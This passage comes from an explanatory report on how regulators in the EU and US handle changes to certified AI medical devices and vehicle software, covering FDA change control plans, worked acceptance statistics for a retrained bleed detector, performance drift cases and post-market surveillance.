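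Test methods and thresholds would have to come from the standards on accuracy and robustness. In its original request of 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies for ways to measure accuracy and, where justified, for levels suited to particular kinds of AI system. The committees can therefore set a minimum for a well-defined task, but they don't have to. The Commission also asked for criteria to judge the competence of people who carry out conformity assessments. Such criteria would give notifying authorities a common basis for awarding the codes in Annex XIV.

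International standards could fill some of the gap, though Cobbaert said that many people had criticised them as inadequate for the Act. He thought the most solid standards on data management came from China, where the medical device authorities already use them. The amended Act requires the Commission to request further standards that cover the AI Act and a product law together. These would especially help reviewers of medical software, who now have to reconcile general AI standards with those for medical devices. They will probably take longest, because they are supposed to build on the harmonised AI standards that are still missing.

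The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards. BSI objected that the standards are voluntary and their timing uncertain. It also argued that notified bodies would put off investing in AI expertise if they did not know when the duties would begin. The European Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead. Notified bodies now know when they have to be ready, but they may have to begin without an agreed way to measure a network's accuracy.

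## Changes to a model after it has been certified

Even a well-equipped notified body examines only one version of a model, using data collected before certification. That evidence can go out of date when the manufacturer retrains the model, when the model adjusts its own weights in use, or when the model stays the same but the patients, scanners or roads around it change. Product law deals mainly with changes to the product, so the manufacturer usually has no application to make when only the surroundings change.

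### Approving a change before the new model exists

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Congress created an exception in December 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change that follows a predetermined change control plan needs no new submission, provided the device remains safe and effective. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device, and the FDA reviews them together.

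The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It covers the 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval routes, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer wants to make. The FDA recommends a small number, each specific enough to test.
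- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It also sets the acceptance criteria.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

Changes must not alter the device's intended use. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software moves a chest X-ray up the radiologist's list if a feeding tube looks misplaced. The plan for this software allows the manufacturer to retrain the network to find more misplaced tubes and to extend the software to more X-ray machines. If the manufacturer also trains the network to find collapsed lungs, the device needs a new submission, even if the new function is just as accurate.

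When a new version misses its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release it. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan. Inspectors should look closely at these repeats, because a manufacturer that explains away enough failures will eventually get a passing result. A manufacturer that departs from its plan is generally selling an adulterated and misbranded device, which is illegal.

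### Retraining the bleeding detector for a new scanner

Suppose hospitals start buying a new make of scanner, and the plan for the program that looks for brain bleeds allows the program's manufacturer to retrain the network for that scanner. The manufacturer collects 4,000 test scans from the new scanners, at hospitals that supplied no training data. If one scan in ten shows a bleed, the set contains about 400 bleeds. The manufacturer also has a test set with 1,000 bleeds from the existing scanners. The table gives a possible acceptance rule and result.

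| Condition set in advance | Result of the retrained version | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| New scanner: the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate lies above 90% | Finds 380 of 400 bleeds (95%); interval starts at 92.4% | Yes |
| New scanner: the interval for the false alarm rate lies below 13% | Flags 396 of 3,600 scans without a bleed (11%); interval ends at 12.1% | Yes |
| Existing scanners: the interval for the change in detection rate excludes a loss of two points or more | Finds 945 of 1,000 bleeds, where the original found 950; change between −1.5 and +0.5 points | Yes |

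The manufacturer may therefore release the new version without asking the FDA. To meet the first condition, the network must detect at least 372 of the 400 bleeds. A network with a true detection rate of 95% has about a 97% chance of doing so, while one with a true rate of 90% has about a 2.5% chance.

The last condition is needed because retraining a network for a new scanner can make it worse on old ones. In this result, the retrained version misses 15 bleeds that the original found and finds 10 that the original missed. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, the network could lose half a point at every update and be 2.5 points worse after five. The FDA therefore recommends comparing a new version with both the original and the most recent one.

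Unlike the notified bodies' questionnaire and ISO/PAS 8800, such a plan includes a numerical pass mark that an outside reviewer approved before anyone knew the result. But the manufacturer still proposes the pass mark, and no reviewer checks the test before release. If the manufacturer picked easy scans for the test, the FDA might find out only at an inspection or after hospitals complained.

### A real update made under a plan

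Fibresolve is a program that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from CT scans. Its manufacturer, IMVARIA, developed a second version under a plan that the FDA had authorised along with the first. The new version adds another type of network, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. The new version found 37 of the 83 cases, compared with 34 for the first, and correctly ruled out the disease in 191 of the other 217 patients, compared with 188.

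The plan required evidence that the detection rate had not fallen by ten percentage points or more, which is a loose limit for a program that originally found only 41% of cases. The measured rate rose by 3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 9.1, so the new version would also have met a limit of two points. But Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, some of whom work for IMVARIA, tested it on the same 300 patients whose results had supported the original authorisation. Reusing them once probably does little harm, but a pass would be weaker evidence with each further update tested on them.

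In Europe, the same update might have needed a new assessment, because the BSI specialists Doerge and Pérez Ruiz hold that a new architecture requires a new certificate.

### Few devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found such plans for 43 of 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%).

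The two studies used different samples, but the public records are also inconsistent. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* (2026) identified 34 radiology AI devices with a plan by April 2026, and the FDA's database did not match the device's own summary for nine of them. The paper dates 22 of the 34 to 2025, leaving 12 for all other years, whereas the study of 168 devices counts 15 in radiology for 2024 alone. By any of these counts, most manufacturers do not have a plan.

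Public descriptions of the plans vary in completeness. Dabek and colleagues looked for a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users, and found all four in 72% of cases. In the radiology review, the public documentation averaged five out of eight points. None of the summaries described continuous performance monitoring or how much drift would lead the manufacturer to retrain. The full plans may contain this information, but a hospital choosing between two products cannot see them.

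Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and suspect that there are unidentified barriers. One may be that a manufacturer has to know what it will want to change before it starts selling the product.

### How European law treats updates

European medical device law relies mainly on the manufacturer's quality system and the notified body's oversight to control changes, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains. The manufacturer must inform the notified body of planned substantial changes to its quality system or its range of devices. For a class III device, it also needs approval for any change that could affect safety or performance. If the bleeding program were in class IIb, the manufacturer's duty to report retraining would depend largely on whether it and the notified body regarded retraining as a substantial change.

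The MDCG's guidance on "significant changes" generally counts a changed algorithm as significant, but not a bug fix. It applies only to devices that manufacturers still sell under certificates from the older device laws.

The AI Act instead requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the intended purpose. Changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation are exempt. The clause containing this exemption refers to systems that continue to learn after sale, but the definition of substantial modification also excludes planned changes in general. The manufacturer of the bleeding program could therefore include its acceptance rule for new scanners in the documentation and retrain later without a new assessment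 under the Act.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description must be, and that device law has no direct equivalent of substantial modification. A manufacturer might therefore be free to release a retrained network under the AI Act but still need its notified body's approval under device law.

The European Commission wants its reform of device law to make certification more predictable and less costly. The reform would introduce predetermined change control plans, which a manufacturer would agree on with its notified body. This would bring Europe closer to the American system. But the FDA can compare all the plans it receives, whereas 51 notified bodies might accept quite different rules for similar programs.

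The AI Act exempts models already on the market, but a significant design change ends the exemption. This discourages updates, because a manufacturer can avoid an outside check of its data by leaving an ageing network unchanged, even if retraining would make the network safer.

### Software updates for cars

UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, governs software updates for vehicles. A carmaker first needs a certificate for its update management system, valid for up to three years. Before each update, it must determine and record whether the new software affects a function covered by a type approval. If so, it must go back to the approval authority, which can either accept the change based on documents or order new tests. Inspectors can use identification numbers for the approved software to check which version a car is running. If an over-the-air update fails, the car must return to the previous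 version or enter a safe state.

A retrained pedestrian detector would affect the approved emergency braking function, so the carmaker would have to notify the authority. The authority could repeat the track tests with a dummy, but a network that had become worse at detecting wheelchair users might still pass. Regulation 156 helps the authority find out about updates but gives it no method for comparing two networks. An acceptance rule like the one for the bleeding program, with separate results for wheelchair users, would partly fill this gap.

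### Models that learn in use

The FDA's guidance also covers updates that software makes by itself, including continuous learning, and suggests that manufacturers set limits on them. According to *AEGIS* (2026), however, manufacturers generally lock their models before selling them.

The FDA also wants to know whether all copies of a model will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital. A model that adapts locally may work better for that hospital's patients, but results from 200 hospitals would then come from 200 different models.

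Frequent updates also weaken a pass mark. A network that finds only 90% of bleeds has about one chance in 40 of passing the test for the new scanner. If software produced a network this poor every week and tested each on 400 fresh bleeds, the chance that at least one passed within a year would be about 70%. A model that updates weekly therefore needs a stricter rule than one retrained once a year.

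### When only the surroundings change

A fixed model can change its behaviour abruptly. In a 2023 study in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, Clarisse de Vries and colleagues ran a commercial mammography program on three years of stored images from a British screening region. At its preset threshold, the program would have recalled 48% of women for further tests, compared with about 5% in practice. Adjusting the threshold to local images reduced the program's recall rate to 13%. After a software upgrade on the mammography machines, that rate roughly tripled, although the program itself had not changed.

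Something similar happened to Epic's model for predicting sepsis, which was in daily use. In a 2021 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Andrew Wong and colleagues counted its alerts at 24 American hospitals as COVID-19 arrived. Alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020. The counts show that the model's output changed greatly, but not how much of it was error, because severe COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis.

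A hospital could notice changes this large within days or weeks by counting alerts, which takes little effort. It would probably miss a smaller decline. In the emergency department from the earlier example, the bleeding program flags 185 of every 1,000 scans. If its detection rate fell from 95% to 85%, it would flag 175, a drop within the normal variation from month to month.

A hospital that sees 100 bleeds a month could compare the program's flags with the final diagnoses and investigate whenever the program misses ten or more bleeds in a month. If the program still worked as approved, this rule would trigger an unnecessary investigation about once in 35 months. A fall in the share of bleeds detected to 85% would have a 94% chance of triggering an investigation in the first month. A clinic that sees ten bleeds a month would need about ten months to collect the same evidence.

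Little in American law requires anyone to monitor a model's performance once it is in use. *AEGIS* notes that a gradual decline in performance is not a reportable event in the United States, so the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture it. European device law goes further by requiring manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. Worsening performance can count as an incident, but manufacturers can report only what hospitals notice. Hospitals also have little guidance on how to monitor performance, since *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review, describes the evidence as sparse and heterogeneous.

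### Continuous certification or a test on the public

Supporters of surveillance argue that it makes certification continuous. Before sale, a manufacturer may have data from three hospitals, but a year later it could have results from 200, including some with scanners that did not exist when it applied. A notified body that examined these results at its periodic audits would know far more about the model than when it issued the certificate.

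Critics reply that this moves the real testing to after sale, with patients and road users as the test subjects. The rule for the emergency department, for example, takes effect only after the program has missed ten bleeds. Radiologists also read those scans, but nobody double-checks a driverless car's decisions.

Manufacturers can limit the harm from a faulty update by releasing updates in stages. Suppose a faulty version finds 85% of bleeds instead of 95%, and each hospital sees 100 bleeds a month. If 200 hospitals install it at once, it will miss about 2,000 additional bleeds in the first month, compared with 50 if only five hospitals install it. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* recommends staged release where appropriate, with rules set in advance for stopping an update or returning to the old version. In its guidance, the FDA asks whether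 the manufacturer has criteria or a plan for returning to the old version, but does not require either.

Surveillance works best for errors that are frequent and easy to recognise, such as false alarms. For rare fatal errors, it needs as much data as testing before sale would. By the rule of three, Tesla's driving system would need 600 million kilometres without a death to show a death rate below the Dutch average of roughly one in 200 million kilometres. The Dutch cars covered about 12 million kilometres a month in their first two months, and at that pace they would need more than four years on a single version of the software. If Tesla updates the network more often than that, the Dutch record cannot establish such a rate for the version on the road unless someone can show that the evidence from older versions still applies.
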